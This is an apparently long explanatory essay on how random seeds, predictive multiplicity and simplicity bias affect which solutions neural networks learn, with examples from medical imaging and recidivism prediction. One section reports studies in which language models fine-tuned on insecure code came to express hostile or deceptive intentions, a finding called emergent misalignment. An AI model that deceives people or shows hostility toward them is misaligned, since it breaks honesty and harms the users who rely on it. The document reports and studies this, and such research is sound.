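Averages are misleading when models fall into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums well and a group that mostly failed. This resembles the invented hospital much more than the ResNet result does. Validation sums drawn from the training lengths would not include 40-digit numbers, so they would not test the ability that separates the two groups.

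One-layer networks were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer ones. Some runs succeeded once networks had three layers, and the proportion of successful runs then rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size might miss this gradual rise and see the ability appear suddenly, because the most common outcome switches from failure to success at some point.

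Training hundreds of large models was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with pretrained Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the last attention layer (which controls which earlier tokens influence the processing of the current one) and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 500 million weights split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With the same mixture, all the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher, but they split in the same way when the data contained fewer exam questions. In this experiment, the larger models needed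 fewer exam questions to become consistent across runs.

The method probably understates the effect of a new seed, because all 80 versions kept the lower layers of one pretrained network. The failures were also obvious, and a developer would not deploy a model that scored 0%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies complete pretraining runs, using the ten seeds of each PolyPythias model size. Abilities again appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task requires.

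### Fine-tuning that causes misaligned behaviour

Seeds may also affect how a language model behaves towards people. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, could make it express hostile or deceptive intentions when asked unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 openly available models, using two seeds for each. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each version completed 240 open-ended sentences three times, and another language model graded the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored on average. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

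| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the first two models as consistently misaligned and the other three as inconsistent. But in all three of those, the insecure version scored worse on both seeds, so the results don't show that the seed switched misalignment on or off. A difference can be significant on one seed and not on the other even when the two seeds don't differ significantly from each other. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how much the outcomes vary.

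The timing of misalignment gives a stronger hint that the seed matters. Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In runs of about 40 steps, Qwen3-235B's last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. On these figures, a developer who stopped both runs at step 20 would have had one apparently well-behaved model and one misaligned model. Testing only their coding would not have shown which one was misaligned.

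Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the original experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The largest effect there was on deception, which was 23.1 percentage points higher with insecure code than with secure code. Because this result doesn't compare seeds, we can't use it to judge whether honesty depends on the seed.

Other findings suggest that much of the outcome is settled before the fine-tuning seed has any effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on their test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better in general. They found no strong example, though changing something other than the schedule might produce one. *Persona Features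 Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o with three seeds on each of several data sets. Bad advice led to broad misalignment and good advice did not, so the content of the data had a clear effect.

### Does scale reduce seed luck?

Several of these experiments suggest that larger models vary less between seeds, in which case seed luck might be a problem only for models small enough for researchers to train repeatedly. The larger PolyPythias models became more alike late in training, the larger adders succeeded more often, and the larger Qwen model learned the exam format with every seed. Two BiT models disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet validation photographs and 25% of ObjectNet photographs, while two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% and 51%.

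The BiT comparison is limited evidence that scale reduces variation between seeds. More accurate models make fewer errors, which limits how often their predictions can differ, and all the BiT models shared one pretraining run, whereas each ResNet-50 was trained from scratch. BiT's accuracy varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast. The contrast result may be partly an artefact, because the ResNet-50 models averaged only 9% accuracy on those images, so their scores could not fall much lower.

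BERT gives a clearer counterexample. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the base version and 2.24 for the large one. Some of this variation comes from using a finite test set. The researchers estimated that with unlimited test data the standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08, so the large version varied about ten times as much. However, this instability shows up in ordinary test scores, where a developer could see it. The same is true of the two failed PolyPythias runs, which also occurred at the largest model size.

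The evidence on both sides mostly concerns variation that developers can already observe. Seed luck concerns which features a model learns, and the case that scale reduces this kind of variation is weaker. Fehlauer and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary text, where a shortcut and a sound feature generally lead to the same prediction, so two models could agree on such text and still differ on a stress test. Their large models also continued to differ most on rare tokens, for which the training data provide the least guidance. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecified features may account for a larger share of the remaining errors on unfamiliar data.

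A model's behavior can also be consistently bad across seeds. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the only two models that became misaligned on both seeds had more than 200 billion weights. If scale reduced the role of luck there, it did so by making misalignment more consistent.

Applying these findings to frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, requires a long extrapolation. The largest earlier repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list produced ten versions of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Madaan and colleagues trained each version on 210 billion tokens in 2024, and the intermediate checkpoints are not public. The experiments on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 involve far larger models, but they repeat only the fine-tuning, so all versions of a given model share the same pretraining. D'Amour's BERT models differed partly because of their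 pretraining seeds, and repeating the fine-tuning would not reveal that part of the variation in a frontier model.

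## What follows for a single answer when equally accurate models disagree on it?

Comparing seeds helps a developer who has many models to choose from, but a patient gets one answer from one model. Suppose fifty of the hospital's hundred models would report pneumonia for her and fifty would not. Her diagnosis then depends on which seed the hospital happened to draw, and she can't tell this from the model's 95% validation score.

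### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure such conflicts. Both compare a baseline model, the one a developer would normally deploy, with the models in its Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set predicts differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set does so.

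Their smallest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four models each get a different group wrong and the other three right, so all four are 75% accurate. Replacing one model with another changes the answers for two groups, the one the old model got wrong and the one the new model gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. But every group has some model that contradicts the baseline on it, so ambiguity is 100%.

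Neither number shows how likely a person's answer is to change. Someone counts towards ambiguity whether one model in a thousand contradicts the baseline or half of them do. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the likelihood with self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process give the same answer for the same person. If B models answer a yes-or-no question, B1 of them with yes and B0 with no, the estimate is

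self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B·(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly. An image from the new hospital might show pneumonia in a patient's lungs but lack the scanner mark. If 60 of the 100 models predict pneumonia and 40 don't, her self-consistency is 1 − 2·40·60/(100·99), or about 0.52. Cooper and colleagues retrained their models on random resamples of the data instead of changing the seed, but the formula works for both methods.

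### How far accurate models can disagree

The share of cases on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so two models that are each 95% accurate disagree on at most 10% of cases. If the baseline's error rate is e and the tolerance is ε, the other model's error rate is at most e + ε, so discrepancy is at most 2e + ε.

Ambiguity can be much higher than the disagreement between any two models, because each additional model can disagree with the others on new cases. If twenty models are each 95% accurate and no two are wrong on the same case, any two disagree on only 10% of cases, but there is no case on which all twenty agree.

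Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, prove a lower limit on agreement for any number of models. If r out of K models get a yes-or-no question wrong, r·(K − r) pairs disagree on it. Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a case. If μ is a whole number, then

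average self-consistency ≥ 1 − μ·(K − μ) / (K·(K − 1)/2),

and there is a small correction if it is not. For the twenty models, μ is 1 and the limit is 1 − 19/190 = 90%, which they exactly reach. If all twenty were instead wrong about the same 5% of cases, they would agree on everything. Accuracy alone doesn't settle which of these situations a developer is in.

### Predictions about released prisoners

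Much of the evidence comes from predicting recidivism, which means committing another crime after release. Marx and colleagues studied eight American data sets using linear classifiers, which add up weighted facts about a person and compare the total with a cutoff. They searched all possible linear classifiers for those that contradict a baseline classifier while being at most one percentage point less accurate. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction at least one of these classifiers changes, ranged from 4% to 53%.

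One of these data sets came from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Ambiguity on this data set was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The baseline was wrong about 32.7% of the people, so the bound would have allowed a discrepancy of up to 66%.

This search finds contrary models even if nobody would ever train them. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models by a standard method, changing only its settings, they found an ambiguity of just 10%. However, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a full search with only 500 decision trees, which it compared with a complete list of over two million small trees that scored close to the best.

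Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and trained simple point-scoring models to predict who would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They tested 78 of these models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models made the same prediction for 91% of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them.

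| Study | Data | Models compared | Tolerance (percentage points) | People with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | COMPAS | All linear classifiers | 1 | 44% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | COMPAS | Over 2 million small trees | 5 | 52% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | COMPAS | 500 retrained trees | 5 | 48% |
| Singh and Castillo | RisCanvi | 78 point-scoring models | 1 | About 30% |

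The Catalan models agreed far more than their accuracy required. An error rate of 35%, roughly that of the models the search started from, would guarantee only about 54% agreement. The models also gave very different weights to the same facts, so they didn't agree because they were near copies. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements they placed on the models, such as not letting an additional risk factor lower a prisoner's score, may have helped. They also caution that a wider search might find acceptable models that contradict these 78.

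Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resamples of the COMPAS data and found that nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency of about 0.5. The models split about evenly on each of these people, so choosing one model to classify them was much like tossing a coin.

### The case for calling such an answer arbitrary

Suppose a prisoner's self-consistency is 0.5 and the deployed model predicts that he will reoffend. An official could explain which facts raised his score, but another equally accurate model would have weighted those facts differently and predicted that he won't. Nothing about the prisoner explains why the prison uses the first model. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the models produced by the training process disagree too much here to justify either prediction. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predicted outcomes depend on the choice of model should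 have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

Frohnapfel and colleagues make a legal version of this argument. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their technical documentation to cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". The researchers argue that overall accuracy can't meet this requirement for someone about whom equally good models disagree. They propose reporting a conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common answer. It would be 0.4 for the patient whose lungs and scanner mark suggest different answers. Under their proposal, the company supplying a system would provide a tool for calculating this ratio, and the organisation using the system would not rely on it alone when the ratio is high.

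No court has tested this reading. When the researchers wrote, the technical standards that will determine how companies measure accuracy were unfinished, and they expected the main high-risk rules to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The same conflict seems to make a correct answer lucky. If a hundred models split evenly on a yes-or-no question, fifty are right either way. A doctor who relies on one of those fifty forms a true belief, but she would have formed a false one if the hospital had drawn one of the other fifty.

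However, the deployed model isn't necessarily guessing when equally accurate models disagree with it. The patient with diseased lungs and no scanner mark has a self-consistency of about 0.52, but the sixty models that use the lungs in her image get her diagnosis right because of her disease. The other forty get it wrong because they depend on the mark. Self-consistency can't distinguish her from a patient whose image leaves the diagnosis open. Her correct diagnosis was partly luck, because the hospital happened to draw one of the sixty, but whether such luck rules out knowledge is a separate question.

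### When no model could know

One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that some disagreements between models reflect noise. If two prisoners have identical files and only one reoffends, any model that uses only the files must be wrong about one of them. Changing the random seed may change which prisoner the model gets wrong, but even the best possible model would leave the same uncertainty.

Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial data set in which this is true by design. Half of the points lie in a region where each label is effectively a coin toss, and the other half are easy to classify, so no model's expected accuracy can exceed 75%. The best model they found scored 78.2% on 2,000 test points, presumably because it happened to match more than half of the random labels.

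They then trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, changing only the seed and the settings. The trees agreed much more than they should have in the coin-toss region, probably because they had all learned the same chance patterns in that one sample. When each tree was trained on a fresh sample, the full disagreement appeared. Retraining 200 trees on resamples of the original data revealed most of it. A hospital that changes only the seed could therefore find that its models agree about a patient even though her image isn't enough to determine the diagnosis.

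A cutoff can also turn a tiny difference into a conflict. If one model puts a prisoner's risk at 49% and another at 51%, a cutoff at 50% gives him opposite labels. Singh and Castillo found that their models' conflicts were concentrated among people with scores near the cutoff. Reporting the estimated risk instead of a yes or no would remove such conflicts.

Equally good models can give the same person quite different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measure of ambiguity to such estimates. For the risk of rearrest, it reports an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. In a COMPAS data set on violent crime, Marx and colleagues had earlier found more ambiguity for African Americans (72.9%) than for Caucasians (37.2%). Which group is most affected thus seems to depend on the data and the measure.

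Noise is a good reason not to blame the seed, but the answer is still a matter of luck. If a prisoner's file doesn't determine what he will do, a correct prediction about him is correct by chance, whichever seed was used. The argument from noise also doesn't apply to the patient with pneumonia, because her image shows the disease and forty of the models miss it.

### When every model makes the same mistake

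Another reply is that a consistent mistake is no better for the person it harms. Cooper and colleagues point out that a training process can be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong. If all hundred models miss a patient's pneumonia, the self-consistency of their predictions for her is 1, but she is worse off than a patient whose pneumonia half of them would detect.

In the Catalan study, all 78 models wrongly predicted a return to prison for 27.8% of the people who stayed out, or about 370 people. Drawing a different one of the 78 models would not have helped any of them. The percentage is the false-alarm rate of a rule the study tested, which predicts a return only if all 78 models do.

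In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral wrong in itself. They worry more about many institutions using the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same data, because this can shut the same person out of a wide range of opportunities.

Disagreement between equally accurate models can protect an applicant from being rejected everywhere. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and half of all equally accurate models would wrongly reject her. If each employer draws its own model at random, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If they all share one randomly drawn model, the chance is one in two. If instead every available model would reject her, all ten employers are certain to do so.

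This reply succeeds against anyone who treats consistency as the goal, but it doesn't make the arbitrary answers acceptable. The two kinds of error also differ in practice. Even before an institution knows the truth about someone, it can find out by retraining that its models disagree about her, but retraining won't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### Averaging and abstaining

Applying a second criterion to equally accurate models may not leave a single model. Marx and colleagues searched their near-best COMPAS models for those with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, and still had 102 models within one percentage point of the best on that criterion.

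A developer can combine the models by averaging their outputs or taking a majority vote. This makes the answer depend less on any one seed and cancels errors that the models don't share. If twenty models are each wrong on a different twentieth of the cases, then on each case nineteen are right, so the majority vote is always correct.

Voting works less well when many models share a shortcut. Suppose the hospital's models always agree with others that use the same feature. With sixty tissue models and forty mark models, the majority vote matches the tissue models and scores 94% at the new hospital, compared with an expected 78.4% for a model drawn at random. With forty tissue models and sixty mark models, the vote matches the mark models and scores 55%, below the 70.6% expected from a random draw.

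Another option is to abstain when the models conflict and let a person decide. Cooper and colleagues average models trained on resampled data and give no answer where self-consistency is low. They report that this improves self-consistency and accuracy. Abstaining should raise accuracy somewhat, because it removes many of the hardest cases from the calculation.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026) tested a combination of averaging and abstaining on language models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In one experiment, 100 versions of BERT classified pairs of sentences by whether they had the same meaning. The researchers took the distance of the average predicted probability from 50% and subtracted a penalty if small changes to the input moved the models' predictions. If the result was below a threshold,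 the question went to a human reviewer.

About 40% of the wrong answers escaped review with a single model, 25% with groups of three, and 15% with all 100. Most of the benefit came with the first ten models. The improvement required human work, since the researchers' rule for setting the threshold allowed about a third of all questions to go to a reviewer, whom they assumed to be always right. Banerjee and colleagues stress that models can agree and still be wrong, and averaging all 100 did not catch every such error. All the models also started from the same pretrained network, so averaging them could not be expected to cancel a mistake that came from pretraining.

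If nobody is available to review the conflicts, an institution can decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns him, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This rule did best of the methods they compared when they gave equal weight to accuracy on people who reoffended and on people who did not. They acknowledge that it misses more people who go on to reoffend. A hospital could not simply copy the rule, because both a missed pneumonia and needless treatment harm the patient.

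All these remedies work only where the models give different answers. If diseased tissue and the scanner mark always appear together at the first hospital, the hundred models always give the same answer there. A vote would change no diagnoses, and a rule that abstains when models conflict would send no patients to a doctor, not even the 5% whom every model misdiagnoses.

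## Does gradient descent choose among equal solutions by chance?

When diseased tissue and the scanner mark always appear together, a model can fit the training data equally well by relying on either one. Gradient descent still ends at one set of weights. In the two-feature example, we can calculate those weights and how much they depend on the seed.

### Two matching features

The model in that example predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the right answer is x1. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every training case, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If we measure error as half the squared difference between the prediction and the answer, the gradients for one training case are

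- for w1: (prediction − x1)·x1
- for w2: (prediction − x1)·x2

At each step, gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate, from each weight. Since x1 = x2, the two gradients are identical. Both weights therefore move by the same amount, and w1 − w2 never changes. Training ends when the weights add up to 1. If they start at a and b, they end at

w1 = (1 + a − b)/2 and w2 = (1 − a + b)/2.

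Suppose x1 = 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and both weights start at 0. The first step adds 0.1 to each weight, the second adds 0.08 and the third 0.064, and both weights converge to 0.5. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.1) adds a total of only 0.1 to each weight and ends at (1, 0), the sound model. A run that starts at (−0.1, 0.9) ends at (0, 1), which relies entirely on the shortcut.

Gradient descent always divides the missing amount equally between the two weights, so this part of the outcome is systematic. The seed sets the difference between the weights. The order of the data has no effect here because every training case moves both weights equally.

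The size of the starting weights determines how much the seed matters. If a and b come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, about 19 runs in 20 end with w1 between 0.36 and 0.64. With a standard deviation of 1, results such as (1.4, −0.4) are common. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinks the difference between the weights, so after long enough training every seed leads to almost the same model.

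### When one feature is larger

Now let x2 be twice x1 in every training case. The gradient for w2 is then twice the gradient for w1, so if both weights start at 0, w2 is always twice w1. The prediction is w1·x1 + 2w1·2x1 = 5w1·x1, which is correct when w1 = 0.2. Training ends at (0.2, 0.4), and x2 supplies 80% of the prediction (0.4 × 2 = 0.8 when x1 = 1). If x2 is absent from a new case where x1 = 1, the model predicts 0.2 instead of 1.

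More generally, if x2 is k times x1, it supplies k²/(1 + k²) of the prediction, which is 90% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 10. Every run that starts from zero gives this result, so chance plays no part. Gradient descent favours the larger feature whether or not it is sound, and would have favoured x1, the sound feature, if x1 had been larger. Engineers can put the columns of a table on a common scale before training, but they can't easily do this for image features, which the network has to compute from the pixels.

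The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so doubling a feature doesn't change the step. Both weights grow together to one third, so x2 supplies 67% of the prediction instead of 80%. The two models make the same prediction whenever x2 is twice x1, so validation can't distinguish them.

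Real networks have several layers. Suppose each feature passes through two successive weights that start out equal, so its effective weight is their product. Each weight's gradient is now proportional to the other weight, so a feature with a larger effective weight gains more at each step. When x1 = x2, training preserves the ratio of the two features' effective weights instead of their difference. The table compares the two designs for very small starting weights.

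| Training data | Starting effective weights | Share from x2, one layer | Share from x2, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = x1 | (0.0009, 0.0001) | 50% | 10% |
| x2 = 2·x1 | (0.0001, 0.0001) | 80% | 99% |

The second layer magnifies both effects. In the first row, a difference of less than a thousandth in the starting weights is enough to make x1 dominate. In the second row, the larger feature supplies almost all of the prediction. x1 would need a much larger starting weight than x2, such as 0.01 against 0.0001, to supply half of the prediction there.

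### The bias towards simple functions

Nobody can follow millions of weights by hand in this way, so researchers run networks many times and count the results. They have found that networks tend to settle on simple functions that fit the data, a tendency called simplicity bias.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They gave the network random weights up to ten billion times, without training it, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all had been equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts suggests that the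 most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude, though this goes far beyond what they could observe directly.

The common functions were simple. A function here is a string of 128 answers, and the researchers measured its complexity by how well the string compresses. A string that alternates between yes and no, for example, compresses well because a short instruction can reproduce it. They argue from a general mathematical result that the probability of a function f has an upper limit of the form

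P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is its approximate complexity in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Intuitively, simple functions are common because a great many settings of the weights produce them.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, examined whether training preserves this bias. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each one fitted the training data, then recorded its answers on test data. They compared the frequency of each set of answers with the probability that random weights would produce it, given that those weights fitted the training data. The two matched closely for several kinds of network and several data sets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. They conclude that the bias of random networks mostly explains which functions training finds, and that the optimiser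 and its settings have smaller effects. However, they calculated the probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

If this account is right, the bias makes some functions much more likely than others, and the seed determines which one training selects. Suppose that only two functions fit the hospital's data and that each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability. If the tissue function were 20 bits simpler than the mark function, it would appear about a million times as often, and the hospital could ignore the seed. The invented 60 to 40 split would require a difference of only about 0.6 bits. The seed should therefore matter most when a sound feature and a shortcut are about equally simple for the network.

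The number of functions at each level of complexity also matters, because it roughly doubles with each additional bit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues show in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that the usual simplicity bias is just strong enough to cancel this growth. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and one picked at random gets half the test cases right on average.

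They then weakened the bias by drawing larger starting weights in a type of network where this has a strong effect. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually learned one of them. It therefore made many more errors than the original network when the true function was simple. Both networks did badly when the true function was very complex. Larger starting weights also lowered accuracy on held-out handwritten digits and photographs.

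A strong simplicity bias reduces the role of chance but does not eliminate it. Even the strongly biased network learned many different functions from 1,000 starting points.

### The architecture or the optimiser?

If random weights already favour simple functions, gradient descent might contribute little beyond finding a solution quickly. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training networks without gradients. One of its methods, guess and check, draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. The paper reported that, with few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on test data as those trained by gradient descent. This supports the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up much more space than those that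 don't.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the tie to an unusual choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks by each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. A larger set would have been impractical, because a random function fits 16 yes-or-no labels only once in 65,536 tries and each extra example halves the odds. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

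The earlier starting weights were so large that the network's error was tiny as soon as it classified the 16 images correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and training effectively stopped before gradient descent could improve the solution. As in the two-feature example, large starting weights made the final model depend more on the initial random draw.

Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Extra width improved the networks trained by gradient descent but not the random ones, so they attribute the improvement to the optimiser. Extra depth hurt both kinds about equally, so they attribute the harm to the architecture (the arrangement of the network's units and layers). *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that, in a simplified problem where the model is a product of matrices, guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth.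 The architecture's effect therefore seems to depend on the problem.

The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the optimiser's bias dominates when training data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias emerges as data increase. If so, results from 16 images may exaggerate the optimiser's role in ordinary training. For seed luck, though, the strength of the bias matters more than its source, because neither the architecture nor the optimiser changes between seeds.

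### When the simplest feature takes over

The bias can be strong enough for a network to ignore every feature but one. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. In the training set, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture perfectly. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time across the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. The networks had learned to use only the digits, which are much easier to tell apart than cars and trucks.

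If a scanner mark is much easier to detect than diseased tissue, a hospital might train a hundred models and find that they all rely on the mark. The failure would then look structural even if a model that relied on tissue could score equally well. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons may be a small example, since position is a simpler clue than shape.

In their 2025 paper *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues looked for tasks on which the bias is harmful. They adjusted the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, to suit each task. For images, the best formulas they found were almost the same as the standard ones. For tables of data and tasks with shortcuts, they found formulas that favoured more complex functions and gave better results. A developer can therefore strengthen or weaken the simplicity bias, but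 needs to know something about the task to decide which to do.

### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if early chance events, such as the draw of starting weights, determine which solution it reaches, and path-independent if all runs reach roughly the same solution. The one-layer model with two equal features is path-dependent because w1 − w2 keeps its starting value throughout training. Weight decay makes it nearly path-independent.

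In some cases, gradient descent provably reaches the same solution regardless of its path. Peleg and Hein cite a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Gradient descent converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. Only one such boundary exists, so with enough training every seed leads to it.

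Deeper networks have no such guarantee, because their low-error settings can lie in separate basins. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds that common optimisers do not sample the settings within a basin in proportion to their volume, which contradicts a strong form of the volume hypothesis. It proposes instead that the hypothesis holds between basins. The distribution of starting weights would then control how runs divide among basins, and the optimiser would control what happens inside each. If so, much of the luck comes from the random draw of starting weights.

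The separate basins of the hundred BERT models fit this account. Juneja and colleagues did not see the same separation in RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data. Longer pretraining may make one set of features stand out so clearly that every fine-tuning run uses it. If so, the path matters less during fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned model still inherits whatever the pretraining run happened to learn. Comparing two models can't establish this, and both are small by current standards.

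Path independence is also no guarantee of a good model. In Shah's experiment, all the runs led to the same narrow solution.

### Are simple features more likely to be sound?

If every seed gave the hospital a model that relies on the scanner's mark, chance would play no part in the choice, but the model would still be unsound. If every seed gave it a model that relies on tissue, the hospital might still have been lucky. Perhaps its scanner happened to leave a faint mark, and training would have produced a model that relies on the mark if it had been brighter. A systematic preference for simple features makes the hospital's success more than luck only if simple features tend to be sound.

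Mingard and colleagues infer from neural networks' success on a wide range of scientific problems that the networks' bias towards simple functions must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise expect most functions of practical interest to have some structure and therefore low complexity. The experiments support the inference, since networks with a weaker bias towards simple functions made more errors on real images. The bias would not have helped if the world had no such structure.

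However, all of this evidence comes from held-back data of the same kind as the training data, on which a shortcut works as well as a sound feature. The evidence that simple functions tend to score well explains why a network that fits its training set is usually accurate on new examples from the same source, but it doesn't show which of two features with equal scores will keep working on data from other sources.

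Many shortcuts are likely to be simple. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray has the same shape in every image, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient. What is simple for a network may also depend on the arbitrary scale of its inputs, as when doubling x2 raised its share of the prediction from 50% to 80%. A doctor who calls an explanation simple usually means that it needs few causes, which is different from needing few pixels.

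A more general objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern what learning can achieve without assumptions about the world. Suppose a network has seen every possible case except two, each with a yes-or-no answer. The missing answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the network predicts, it will get both right in one of these four worlds, one right in two of them and neither right in the last. Its average score is 50%, the same as any other method's, including one that prefers the most complex function it can find.

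This calculation gives all four worlds equal weight. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg objects that this kind of uniform assumption, which the original theorem also makes, begs the question, because it amounts to assuming a world so random that nobody could learn anything from it. So the theorem gives us no reason to think that simplicity is useless in the actual world. But Sterkenburg accepts that every learning method does badly in some possible situations, a weaker result that doesn't need the uniform assumption. Every method therefore depends on inductive assumptions, which go beyond the data and suit some situations better than others. The simplicity bias is one of these assumptions, and the data that leave two features tied can't justify it.

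In statistical learning theory, simplicity is useful even if nature isn't simple. If a developer picks the model with the lowest training error from a sufficiently limited class, that model will probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the class. Sterkenburg points out that simplicity is a condition for this guarantee, not in itself a sign of truth. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, so it would not extend to a second hospital. He also doubts that the classical theory describes today's very large networks, which generalise well despite having far more weights than is advisable under that theory.

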